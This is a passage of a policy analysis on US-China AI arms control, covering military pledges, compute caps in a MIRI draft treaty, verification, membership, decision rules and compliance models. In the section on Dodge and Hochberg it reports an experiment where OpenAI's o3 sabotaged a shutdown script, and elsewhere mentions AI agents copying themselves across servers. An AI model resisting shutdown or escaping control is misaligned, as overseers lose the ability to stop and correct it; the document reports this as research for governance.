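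The "joint guardrails" that Trump announced on 20 November are even vaguer, since he gave no details. A day earlier he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026). *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". That condition probably rules out a halt on training but leaves almost everything else in the table open.

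| Commitment | Who has confirmed it | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use (2024) | Both governments | Rules for AI that advises leaders, and any verification |
| Human involvement in military decisions (2026) | Bessent, for the American side | A written text, a definition of "major", and any verification |
| "Joint guardrails" (2026) | Trump | Content, a timetable, and any verification |

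A pledge can do harm if it is so vague that nobody can tell whether it has been broken. War on the Rocks argues that even a voluntary measure can give early warning, because a state that departs from expected behaviour reveals something about its intentions. But this works only if others can recognise the departure. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 barred American and Soviet crews from simulating attacks by aiming weapons at each other's passing ships, and any captain could see whether the other side had complied. Compliance with the Shenzhen understanding can't be checked this way, because the word "involved" is too vague. If Washington spent less on protecting its forces from a sudden automated attack because of the understanding, it would be less safe than if the leaders had never discussed the subject.

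A better text would list the decisions that count as major, such as attacking the other country's territory or its early-warning satellites. It would also set a minimum time for a person to review each decision and require a record of who approved it. Neither side would show its records to the other in peacetime, but each could demand the other's records after an incident.

### Attacks, thefts and misuse

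States already have some experience with bans on attacking certain targets. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed that states should not unlawfully damage each other's critical infrastructure. In 2024 American agencies accused Chinese state hackers of hiding in the networks of American energy and water companies to prepare for a possible conflict. If the accusation was correct, the hackers could have argued that they had not broken the 2015 agreement because they had not damaged anything yet.

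A ban on AI attacks has to cover breaking into a system as well as damaging it, at least for the most sensitive systems. The United States and China could agree to keep AI agents out of each other's nuclear command networks. Their intelligence agencies would lose a possible source of information, but each state would no longer have to guess whether an intruder was spying or preparing to disable its weapons. A victim would still have to prove who sent the agent, which would be easier if the other government had promised to answer questions and preserve logs.

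Security standards for model weights are easier to accept, because a state gains from protecting its own developers against theft even if no other state does the same. Each government would probably want its rival's laboratories to be safe from criminals but open to its own spies, so neither would let the other test its defences. They could instead publish a common standard and have their own auditors apply it. Protecting weights from theft is pointless if the developer then publishes them, so the standard would also have to specify which models are too dangerous to publish. Both governments would find that hard, since each wants its own country's open-weight models to spread.

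Safeguards against biological and cyber misuse have a similar problem, since users can remove them from a downloaded model. They are fairly easy to verify on models that stay on the developer's computers. Without seeing the weights, foreign testers could use the product as any customer would and try to make it help with a forbidden task. Anthropic and OpenAI would have to make an exception for Chinese testers, because both restrict access in China. Testing the public version would not cover an unprotected version inside the company or the government, but private attackers are much less likely to have that one.

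The United States has the beginnings of a domestic system to build on. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* reports that the companies that signed September's White House accord have now agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and, by 31 January 2027, to set minimum standards for internal controls, partly to stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. The accord is voluntary, so it falls short of the demand from Yuyuantantian, the account linked to Chinese state media, that American safety rules bind American companies, but the audits would give Washington something to show Beijing.

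### Limits on research and training

If AI systems did most of the research to improve their successors, capabilities could advance faster than governments could agree on a response. States could require a named person to approve each change to a model's training, or limit the computing power that AI agents may use for research. Either rule would leave developers freer than a cap on training would, but would be harder to inspect. Inspectors can look for a large training run by its power use, whereas an AI agent improving a training program looks much like one writing any other software. Human approval could also become a formality, as with the officer and the 200 targets.

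The most detailed proposal for a cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation whose leaders expect superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead and all countries would eventually join. People could keep using today's AI, but nobody could train a significantly more capable general model.

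The draft sets three limits on training. The last two columns show what these limits mean in practice, assuming that each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, as in the earlier example.

| Limit | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s | H100s needed to reach it in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training new models | Above 10^24 | 5 years | 290 |
| Ban on further training of existing models | Above 10^23 | 6 months | 29 |
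| Approval and monitoring | Above 10^22 | 18 days | 3 |

These limits are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times as much as the treaty would allow for a new model. They chose conservative figures because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they describe the numbers as guesses that negotiators could change.

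Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, have fast connections to each other or work on the same task. A university with three eight-chip servers in one building would fall under the rule. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. Tamper-resistant devices might later replace some of their visits.

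Scher and colleagues intend the 16-chip rule to make illegal training on unmonitored chips too slow to be worthwhile. The rule would work well for new models, which would take five years to train, but less well for existing ones. Someone who downloaded a powerful open-weight model could exceed the limit on further training in six months without owning a cluster that the treaty covers.

The treaty would also restrict research, because the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by about a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and a developer could train it without asking anyone. A single invention can also speed up this decline. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

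Under the draft, monitored training runs could use only methods on an approved list, and governments would ban research that advances general AI or undermines verification. Self-driving cars and other specialised uses would remain legal. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, few enough for governments to keep track of using interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They regret having to propose these restrictions, but argue that limiting chips alone would fail.

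States would reach the full treaty in phases, starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and adding more demanding ones as political support grew. The restrictions would last until researchers could show years of success in making AI systems pursue the goals people give them, which might take decades.

Some of the case for the draft has weakened since 2025. Scher and colleagues wanted AI development to stop before anyone trained a model that could do catastrophic harm simply by being run, because once such a model exists, a regime has to control the use of AI as well as its training. Anthropic's Mythos Preview may already be close to that point. A treaty signed now would probably need more intrusive rules than those in the draft.

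### Who would accept the MIRI draft

The treaty would protect the United States from Chinese models and from accidents in its own laboratories. But the country would stop extending its lead, and companies that have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, expecting better models, would lose much of what they paid for. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the lost lead and the damage to financial markets as drawbacks. Trump's remark about "trillions of dollars" rules out this treaty more clearly than it does any other measure in the table.

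The draft treaty doesn't address China's objection that it would be kept in second place, a position it refuses to accept. Nobody would have to delete an existing model, so American companies could keep using models better than any China has, while China could not legally train its own to match them. Negotiators could fix this by requiring every model above a common level to be switched off, or by guaranteeing China access to the American ones, but Washington would resist either change. Both governments would also have to let inspectors stay in their data centres.

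Russia has less to lose, since it has no leading developer, and it would gain some assurance that no new AI could threaten its nuclear forces. But it would dislike taking orders from a council whose first members are the United States and China, and so would middle powers. Middle powers would get the protection they want from foreign accidents, but a national developer such as Canada's Cohere would need foreign approval for most of its training, and the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean suppliers would probably sell less.

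Smaller states would have to give up almost no AI training. The draft suggests offering them security and access to AI infrastructure in return for joining, but it would also deny AI chips to countries that stayed out. A government that already fears gatekeeping, as Pakistan's does, would see this as a threat.

The cap might also be too low to enforce. At the 2025 price, the 290 chips for a 10^24 run would cost about $9 million, which thousands of companies, universities and criminal groups could afford. The 29,000 chips for a 10^26 run would cost about $900 million. Inspectors checking chips at random among a million would need about 10,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 290. Many small violations would soon make governments treat violations as normal, and a serious one would be easier to hide among them.

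In the draft's favour, anyone who slightly exceeded 10^24 would gain little, because better models already exist. A violation large enough to matter would need far more chips and be easier to find. Even so, a cap is more likely to last if it starts at a level inspectors can enforce and comes down as their methods improve.

### The case against AI arms control

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that any limit would harm the side that obeyed it. Dodge and Hochberg expect that American authorities would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They also argue that slowing everyone down would help China because China is behind. They consider meaningful verification almost impossible, since the same model can do legal work, write phishing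 messages and help design proteins without any change an inspector could see. They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, cloud computing, software and skilled people instead.

They support this with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's record of breaking arms control agreements. The strongest example for their argument is biological weapons. In 1972, three years after the United States had renounced these weapons, the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union went on to build an enormous secret programme. A cap on AI training with equally weak verification would deserve the same criticism.

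But Dodge and Hochberg's argument is weaker against a cap that inspectors can check. They acknowledge that the other powers knew Germany was violating the Versailles treaty and lacked the will to respond. Better inspection would not have helped, so the example supports settling the response in advance. They also claim that computing power is not open to inspection, yet their alternative depends on tracking chips well enough to keep them away from China. They admit that enforcement lets some chips through, and cite Singapore's prosecution of three men over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips.

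Their claim that Beijing strongly prefers arms control because it plans to cheat is also hard to reconcile with China's behaviour. A government that planned to cheat would welcome proposals to slow down, but China has rejected them.

Denying China chips would not reduce the risk of accidents in American laboratories, a danger that Dodge and Hochberg describe. They cite an experiment in which, in 79 of 100 runs, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down. When the researchers told it to allow the shutdown, it did so in 7 of 100 runs. Dodge and Hochberg disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote this part of their article. They conclude that the United States should develop AI as fast as possible, which would give it less time to prevent accidents.

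### Preparing for danger without limiting progress

A state can also reduce the harm that AI could do without slowing its development. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that no rival expects an attack to succeed. Frelinger and Mueller reject both an all-out race and restrictions on progress, and are inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) similarly treats resilience as part of competing well.

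Unlike a treaty, this strategy does not need China's agreement, so the United States could begin immediately, and it would keep its lead and its secrets. The strategy could also make a later treaty easier. A newsletter from RAND, the research organisation where Frelinger and Mueller work, describes the AGI race as a prisoner's dilemma that could give way to cooperation if the two countries decided that the risks outweighed the benefits of being first. Good defences reduce those benefits, which makes both countries more likely to reach that decision.

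However, defences may not keep up with attacks. Scher and colleagues argue that some attacks, probably including biological ones, will be much cheaper than any defence against them. Even where defenders can eventually win, AI may for a time be able to attack computer networks whose flaws nobody has yet fixed. Resilience also does little to reduce the chance of losing control of AI. China might see some American defences as preparation for an attack, particularly if they could also stop the missiles it relies on for retaliation.

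Frelinger and Mueller's strategy therefore works better as a foundation for limits than as a replacement for them. It is safer than enforcing limits by sabotage, a threat that *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes as not credible between nuclear powers.

### Calls for pacing

Several people who build frontier AI have asked governments to slow it down. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the Indian news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). VOA reports that in November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI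 officer, wrote that AI researchers would have to leave the "default path" for people to keep control. Representative Yassamin Ansari shared his essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

Companies could admit evaluators on their own, but the other measures would require governments to act. Competitors that agree to delay their products risk prosecution under American antitrust law, so Congress or the Justice Department would have to permit such agreements. Governments would also need a law binding developers that refuse to join, the power to stop a training run, and enough technical staff to know when to use that power. Trump showed no interest in any of this before the September summit, writing that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026).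 Members of Congress and AI industry leaders had urged him to pursue a safety framework with Xi.

Governments would also have to decide what to slow. Suppose that each year the compute used for the largest models quadruples, close to the trend Epoch AI measured in 2024, and better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as useful. Effective compute would then grow 12-fold a year.

| Rule on training compute | Growth in effective compute over two years | Equivalent progress at the normal pace |
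|---|---|---|
| No limit | 144 times | 2 years |
| May only double each year | 36 times | 1.4 years |
| Frozen | 9 times | 0.9 years |

Even a complete freeze on compute would slow progress by only a little more than half. The real effect might be larger, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms, but the calculation explains why Scher and colleagues felt they had to restrict research too.

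A limit that rises on a published schedule would suit China better than either a freeze or Amodei's plan, under which the United States would keep its chip controls. Suppose the largest American training run is at the limit and the largest Chinese one uses a quarter as much compute. If the limit doubled each year while China's compute quadrupled, China would reach the limit in two years. China would need chips to do so, and Washington would be agreeing to lose its lead in training compute on a known date. That is a large concession, but Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that American and allied control over the key technologies has a half-life of five to ten years. If those estimates are right, Washington could get more in exchange for that control now than it could later.

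## Coordination: membership, common standards and decisions

Coordination means that members jointly settle questions about how their rules apply, so that the rules match and change together. Suppose the United States and China had accepted a training limit that doubles every year, admitted inspectors to check it and opened a line for warnings. They could still quarrel within months over how to count a training run that mixes several kinds of chip, or over a third-country developer that exceeds the limit.

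Coordination covers five tasks. Members need common tests, so that officials in Beijing can rely on a result from London. They need capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a duty begins, such as a duty not to publish a model's weights. They have to match their export controls and their rules on hosting, which determine who may run which models in their data centres. They also need a joint plan for emergencies and a way to revise these arrangements as AI changes.

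Common tests are the easiest to coordinate, because once most states use one test, few gain by using another. Controls are harder, because a developer turned away by nine countries can move to a tenth. In an emergency, the slowest member matters most, because an AI agent that has copied itself to servers in several countries survives if even one of those countries fails to disconnect it. Each member would therefore need an official with legal authority to order a data centre offline at any hour.

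A government that acts alone can make it harder for countries to agree on matching controls. On 20 November Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad and announced penalties for those that try, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The ban would bring more chips under direct American control. But Gulf governments that lost their data centres would have less reason to copy American rules about customers, and Chinese companies could offer to build replacements.

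### Choosing members rule by rule

Designers can choose a regime's members by checking, for each rule, whether a state outside the regime could defeat it. A state could do so by doing what the rule forbids, or by supplying or sheltering others who do. If an outside state could do this on a scale that matters, either it has to join or the designers need a different rule.

A hotline between Washington and Beijing needs only two members. No other government can stop either from warning the other, and each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. Other countries need to be warned separately, because an AI accident can harm them too, as one harmed Australia.

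Chip accounting needs more members, because a register of new chips fails if one major factory ships chips without recording them. It needs Taiwan and South Korea, which make advanced chips and their memory; the United States, whose companies design most of them; and China, which makes its own. The Netherlands and Japan matter because they sell the machines and materials that a new factory would need, and they could refuse to supply one that stayed off the register. The Dutch would probably accept a register more readily than export controls, because a register would record sales without stopping them. Giambertoni (2026), in *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, considers the controls on ASML's sales to China necessary but finds that they reduce the revenue that funds research on which American AI hardware depends.

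Taiwan is the difficult case for membership, because Beijing would not sign a treaty that treated Taiwan as a state. The World Trade Organization (WTO) avoided this problem by admitting customs territories as well as states. Taiwan joined as a customs territory in January 2002, a few weeks after China joined, and a chip register could admit it the same way.

Safeguards on open-weight models require the participation of every state where developers release sufficiently dangerous models, because a single release makes a model available worldwide. For frontier models, those states are mainly the United States and China, and both have a reason to refuse. Daniels and Dohmen (2026), in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, examine how developers in both countries use open models to gain influence, and recommend more American support for such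 models.

The list of states that could defeat this rule will also grow. In the RAND model in Sytsma's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026), the cost of reproducing a capability falls once someone has demonstrated it, so more and more actors find it worth acquiring. The 29,000 chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $900 million at 2025 prices. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, the same capability would take about $11 million worth of chips four years later, which developers in dozens of countries could afford. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a US-China agreement without global enforcement would likely last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Designers should therefore ask who could defeat the rule within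 a set period, such as the next two years, and ask again before that period ends.

The more members a rule needs, the more easily it can fail. If each necessary state had a 90% chance of joining, and each decided independently, two states would both join 81% of the time, six would all join 53% of the time, and twenty would all join only 12% of the time. In practice, governments respond to each other's decisions, which could raise or lower these odds. Still, where two rules would reduce the same danger, it is better to start with the one that needs fewer members.

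The test has one serious gap. It leaves out states that could not undermine the regime but could still be harmed by AI. The Maldives, for example, could not defeat a training limit, but an AI accident could shut down its hospitals. The decision rules have to give such states a say.

### Two states, a club or the UN

| Start with | Main gain | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China | Speed, and the two states whose conduct matters most | Chip suppliers, and everyone who must comply later |
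| A club of willing states | Common standards, with access to models as a reward | Probably China |
| The UN | Legitimacy and reach | Taiwan and, at present, the United States |

The case for starting with Washington and Beijing is strongest for military AI. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, argue that no broader consensus on military guardrails is possible until those two agree. But they may agree on very little. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP before the Shenzhen summit that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times.

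Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed the best-known club in July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes a forum that would set safety standards, analyse risks and make AI available to the countries and companies that follow the rules. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the forum would certify countries and companies, and those that failed to comply could lose access to frontier models and markets.

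Altman cites the IAEA as evidence that rivals can govern a dangerous technology together, but a forum led by the United States would conflict with China's demand for equal status. Access to American models, the reward for joining, could also be cut off. In June a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access briefly forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models, one of which it restored about the time Altman's article appeared. A government that joined for the models would be relying on Washington not to restrict access again, and could reduce that risk by downloading a Chinese model.

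Chesterman and Hall replied to Altman in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), calling on governments to begin building a global agency at the UN rather than leave AI to a handful of companies or powerful states. The UN can produce texts that nearly every state accepts. In 2021, all the member states of UNESCO, its education and science agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics, despite strong opposition from Russia and Iran during the talks. But *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that UN procedure and the size of countries' diplomatic staffs affect how much each state takes part, even where all may attend. The United States was only an observer at UNESCO in 2021, and it has since rejected any UN role in controlling AI.

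Existing bodies offer little to build on for a rule that needs both wide membership and a focus on danger. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) scores 15 AI institutions and agreements on whether they put more stress on rights and safety or on sovereignty, development and openness. All eight that lean towards rights and safety restrict their membership in some way. The four open to every state, two of them Chinese initiatives, either lean the other way or are evenly balanced. The scores are based on founding documents and the researchers' own judgement, and four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. But the pattern fits governments' stated priorities, since most developing countries put access to AI ahead of its dangers. A universal rule on open weights will probably have to come with help for development.

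The three routes suit different rules, so a designer doesn't have to pick one. The two powers can open a hotline immediately. A chip register can begin with the six members listed above, and a rule on open weights can begin with the states whose developers publish the most capable models and go to the UN later. Each arrangement should have an accession clause from the start that lets any state join if it takes on the duties. Otherwise the founders can demand concessions unrelated to safety from states that join later.

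### An agency, a complex or a network

The Institute for Law & AI's review *International AI Institutions* sorts proposals for new bodies into seven models: building scientific consensus, building political consensus and norms, coordinating policy, enforcing restrictions, responding to emergencies, joint research, and distributing benefits. The institutional question is how many of these jobs one organisation should do.

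A single agency like the IAEA would hold all the evidence in one place, so inspectors who found chips missing could easily compare findings with analysts who had noticed an unexplained power bill. It could also train its own staff and build a reputation separate from any government's. However, such an agency takes time to build, and a new AI treaty would have no existing one to use. The IAEA opened in 1957, more than a decade before the NPT gave it most of its inspection work. Relying on one agency would also let a member weaken every function at once by withholding its dues.

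The "regime complex" avoids that risk, and it suits the membership test because each institution can have different members. The Carnegie Endowment acknowledges that some problems are not covered by any institution, and that a dissatisfied state can turn to a friendlier forum or set up a rival one. Carnegie cites cyberspace as a warning of how badly rules can fragment when the major powers are at odds.

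Kerry and colleagues argue more enthusiastically for decentralisation. They compare AI governance to the internet, where many connected networks keep information moving even if one fails, and they think that attempts to centralise are premature. The comparison works well for research and warnings, which benefit from having several routes, but badly for prohibitions, because a developer turned down by one forum would want to go to another, just as internet data goes round a blockage. Kerry and colleagues also note that engineers had to add security to the internet after building it. A regime for dangerous models may not have the chance to add security later.

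The third form, a network of national institutes, already exists. In December 2025 its members renamed it from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK took over as coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

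The network's main product so far is a guidance document for independent evaluators, completed around the time of its 2026 meeting in Seoul. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) outlines the contents in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026): how to define what a test is for, make results comparable, draw out a model's full ability, and keep records. The network's next topic is AI agents. This is useful groundwork, but the network does not include China and has no power to give orders. Its members also don't treat it as neutral ground. In February, NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the American institute, said the institute would "advocate for U.S. interests" there.

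The best arrangement is probably a mixture. The network could write tests, a small agency could employ the inspectors and keep the chip register, and the United States and China could keep their own direct line. Inspection most needs a single employer, because a state can play several inspectorates off against each other. All these bodies would need the same definitions, or one could classify a model as dangerous while another classified it as ordinary.

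### Agreeing on what a test shows

AI policy lacks agreed definitions. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026), "AI safety" means at least four different things to different communities, so summits and bills use the same term for different problems. A threshold must be defined far more exactly, with a named task, a pass mark, a model version, and a rule for how much effort testers put in.

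The number of attempts a tester allows can decide the result. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of breaking into a test network on any one attempt, and the threshold is a 50% chance of success. A tester who allows one attempt would correctly place the model well below the threshold, while a tester who allows ten independent attempts would correctly place it well above, with a success rate of 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. The rule should allow for repeated attempts because a real attacker can usually try more than once, but a developer would have a strong incentive to argue for a single attempt.

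States may also refuse to take part. *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends internationally accepted tests for military AI, including the systems that warn of a nuclear attack. It acknowledges that a state might hide a system that performs badly, or stay away to avoid revealing one that performs well. Governments could avoid this by writing the tests together and keeping their own scores private. If China's early-warning software failed, for example, only China would know, and it would want to fix the fault.

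### Who declares a threshold crossed

Suppose members agree that they will all block the release of any model able to take over a power grid without human help. The British institute gives a new American model ten attempts and concludes that it crosses this threshold. The American institute gives it one attempt and concludes that it doesn't. The network publishes guidance on testing but doesn't rule on results. The UN's scientific panel doesn't recommend policy. The line between Washington and Beijing is for warnings of accidents, and no accident has happened. The Security Council could act, but the United States has a veto. The company therefore releases the model, even though every official has followed the rules and every government still accepts the threshold.

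The Genocide Convention obliges its members to prevent genocide, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for promptly deciding whether one is under way. During the killing in Rwanda in 1994, American officials avoided the word "genocide" for weeks, partly because they feared that using it would commit them to act.

An international AI security body would need to decide quickly, as well as have the power to decide. The IAEA's board of 35 states can find a member in breach of its obligations, but it made its finding against Iran in September 2005, more than three years after an Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear sites in August 2002. A frontier model would be long out of date after a delay of that length.

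The voting threshold matters as much as who votes. Suppose five experts judge a model independently, each with an 80% chance of being right.

| Votes needed to declare a crossing | Chance of catching a real one | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 33% | 0.03% |
| Any three | 94% | 6% |
| Any one | 99.97% | 67% |

Giving every member a veto is equivalent to the first row of the table. Governments would do worse than the experts, because a state whose own developer is at risk may vote no regardless of the evidence. A majority does well on both counts, but judges who share the same tests will tend to make the same mistakes, so adding votes would help less in practice.

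Two draft treaties from people close to MIRI take opposite approaches to who makes decisions. *Article III* of the treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two of MIRI's leaders, creates a council of 15. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no vetoes, and a simple majority can order an inspection at short notice. Inspectors could therefore enter an American data centre even if the United States and China both objected, which neither country would accept. Scher and colleagues give their council only two initial members, the United States and China, arguing that fewer parties can change the rules faster. That is true while the two agree, but either can block any decision when they don't.

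The book's treaty handles emergencies better by letting the agency's director-general change the compute limits at once if delay would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, by majority vote if its members cannot reach consensus within 24 hours. A tied vote therefore restores the old limits. The drafters could instead let a change stand until a majority votes to lift it. The WTO adopted a still stronger version in 1995, when rulings on trade disputes became binding unless every member, including the winner, voted to reject them, which ended the losing side's veto. But the United States later blocked the appointment of appeal judges, and since December 2019 there has been nobody to hear appeals. To avoid a similar gap, an AI regime would need a deputy who takes over automatically when a post falls vacant.

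### Changing the rules in time

With algorithms improving threefold a year, a fixed compute limit becomes 1.7 times looser in six months and 27 times looser in three years. Ordinary treaty amendments are too slow to keep up. The amendment that strengthened the convention on protecting nuclear material, for example, took almost 11 years to enter into force. The treaty should therefore set out members' duties and leave the numerical limits to an annex that members can change quickly.

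The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, shows how such a procedure can also divide power. If its members cannot reach consensus on tightening limits for chemicals the treaty already covers, they can do so by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developed countries and a majority of developing ones. The new limit binds all members six months later, including those who voted against it. An AI regime could require any change to its limits to have the consent of the United States, China and a majority of the other members. Each of the two major powers could then block limits it opposed, but they could not change the limits without the support of most other members.

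Because there are so many ways to block a change, the rule that applies when members cannot agree matters a great deal. Members could add a schedule to the annex that lowers the compute limit automatically as measured efficiency improves. A state that wanted to keep the existing limit would then have to win a vote and could not do so by stalling.

The authority to declare that a threshold has been crossed should be divided differently. Washington will not let foreigners shut down an American company, but it might let a technical director delay a release for 30 days while a second team repeats the test, if Chinese companies faced the same delay. Harsher measures, such as cutting off a developer's chips, would need the consent of both the United States and China. Other members could have the right to demand a test of any model in use on their territory, so a country like the Maldives could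 start the process but not decide its outcome.

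## Testing whether states would defect

A regime with good inspectors, clear thresholds and quick decisions will still collapse if an important member does better by breaking its rules. Before anyone signs, a designer can check for this problem by working out which of each state's interests the draft leaves unmet, what kind of defection each gap is likely to cause, and whether the state would gain more by defecting than it would risk.

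### From unmet interests to defection

| Unmet interest | Likely defection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A say in the rules | Refusing to join | A middle power stays out of a regime that Washington and Beijing wrote alone |
| Assurance that rivals comply | Cheating in secret | A government hides a cluster of chips because it assumes its rival has one |
| Benefits promised for joining | Complying only in form | A smaller state passes the required law but never closes the illegal data centre |
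| Terms that match its power | Withdrawing | A country that has caught up leaves a cap that dates from when it was behind |

These pairs describe tendencies, and a state can react in more than one way. They are useful because each form of defection needs a different remedy. For example, a seat on the council could bring in a country that stayed out because it had no vote, but it will not calm a government that expects its rival to cheat, where more inspectors might help.

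Secret cheating does the most damage, because other members keep restraining themselves while it lasts. Hollow compliance is the hardest to prove, because a government can blame a lack of money or staff, sometimes truthfully. It may also want to comply but fail to control its own officials. During China's campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, some local governments under-reported emissions to protect their industries until Beijing sent inspection teams.

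### The compliance inequality

Let d be the chance that other members catch a violation, L the violator's loss if they do, and W its gain if they don't, both compared with what it would get by complying. On average, cheating is worth (1 − d)W − dL. A state therefore complies if

d × L ≥ (1 − d) × W

or, rearranged, if d is at least W ÷ (L + W). The numbers in the table are illustrative, since nobody can measure these quantities for a real government.

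| Gain, W | Loss, L | Detection needed, d | Violations the regime can afford to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 67% | 1 in 3 |
| 100 | 5 | Just over 95% | 1 in 21 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 99.5% | 1 in 201 |

Only the ratio of W to L matters. If the gain is twice the loss, the regime can miss a third of violations and still deter them. If the gain is 20 times the loss, it must miss fewer than one in twenty, so even an inspectorate that catches 90% of violations would not deter them.

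### Why belief in a decisive advantage is such an obstacle

W depends on what leaders believe. Suppose a president thinks a secret project has a 10% chance of giving the country lasting dominance, which the president values at 1,000, and is worth nothing otherwise. W is then 100. Even though this president is 90% convinced by James Fearon's argument that AI will not let anyone disarm a nuclear power, the regime still needs to catch more than 95% of violations. A government motivated by fear can have the same W as one motivated by ambition, because if it expects its rival to cheat, it will count escaping domination as part of the gain from cheating.

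The inequality leaves out the chance that a race ends in catastrophe for everyone, including the winner. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, include it in a model of two rival blocs. They set the value of mutual compliance at 1. U is the value of winning a race, P is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and Q is the chance that the first to defect goes on to win. Losing the race and catastrophe both count as zero. The agreement is stable if

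U × (1 − P) × Q < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, neither side should defect unless it has at least a 74% chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think that quick detection would keep a defector's chance of winning closer to 50%, because the other side could start racing almost as soon as the defector did.

The result depends heavily on U. If winning is worth 2, the limit on Q falls from 74% to 56%. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state simply wanting as many resources as possible might value winning at up to 10. At that value, even a state with a 50% chance of winning would defect unless it put the chance of catastrophe above 80%.

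The model probably overstates how easy agreement would be. It treats losing to a rival as no better than extinction, but Aarne and Petrie concede that most states would rather lose to other people than die because of an AI. Their 10% estimate rests mainly on a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Compliance, however, would depend on how likely presidents and their advisers think such an outcome is. If evidence of danger persuaded them, it would improve compliance as much as better inspection would.

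### Breakout time

Detecting a violation helps only if other states can still respond. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) therefore recommends comparing the time it takes to discover a violation with the breakout time, then checking whether other states could disrupt the project in the time between discovery and breakout. It also recommends that designers consider what position the major powers would be in if the regime collapsed, and how to move from the present situation to the proposed one.

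In the inequality, d should therefore mean the chance of catching a violation early enough for other states to respond. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance each week of finding a hidden project. If the project needs 20 weeks to succeed and other states need eight weeks to respond, inspectors must find it within the first 12 weeks. Their chance of doing so is 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72%.

| Breakout time | Time others need to respond | Weeks in which detection helps | Chance of catching it in time |
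|---|---|---|---|
| 20 weeks | 2 weeks | 18 | 85% |
| 20 weeks | 8 weeks | 12 | 72% |
| 10 weeks | 2 weeks | 8 | 57% |
| 10 weeks | 8 weeks | 2 | 19% |

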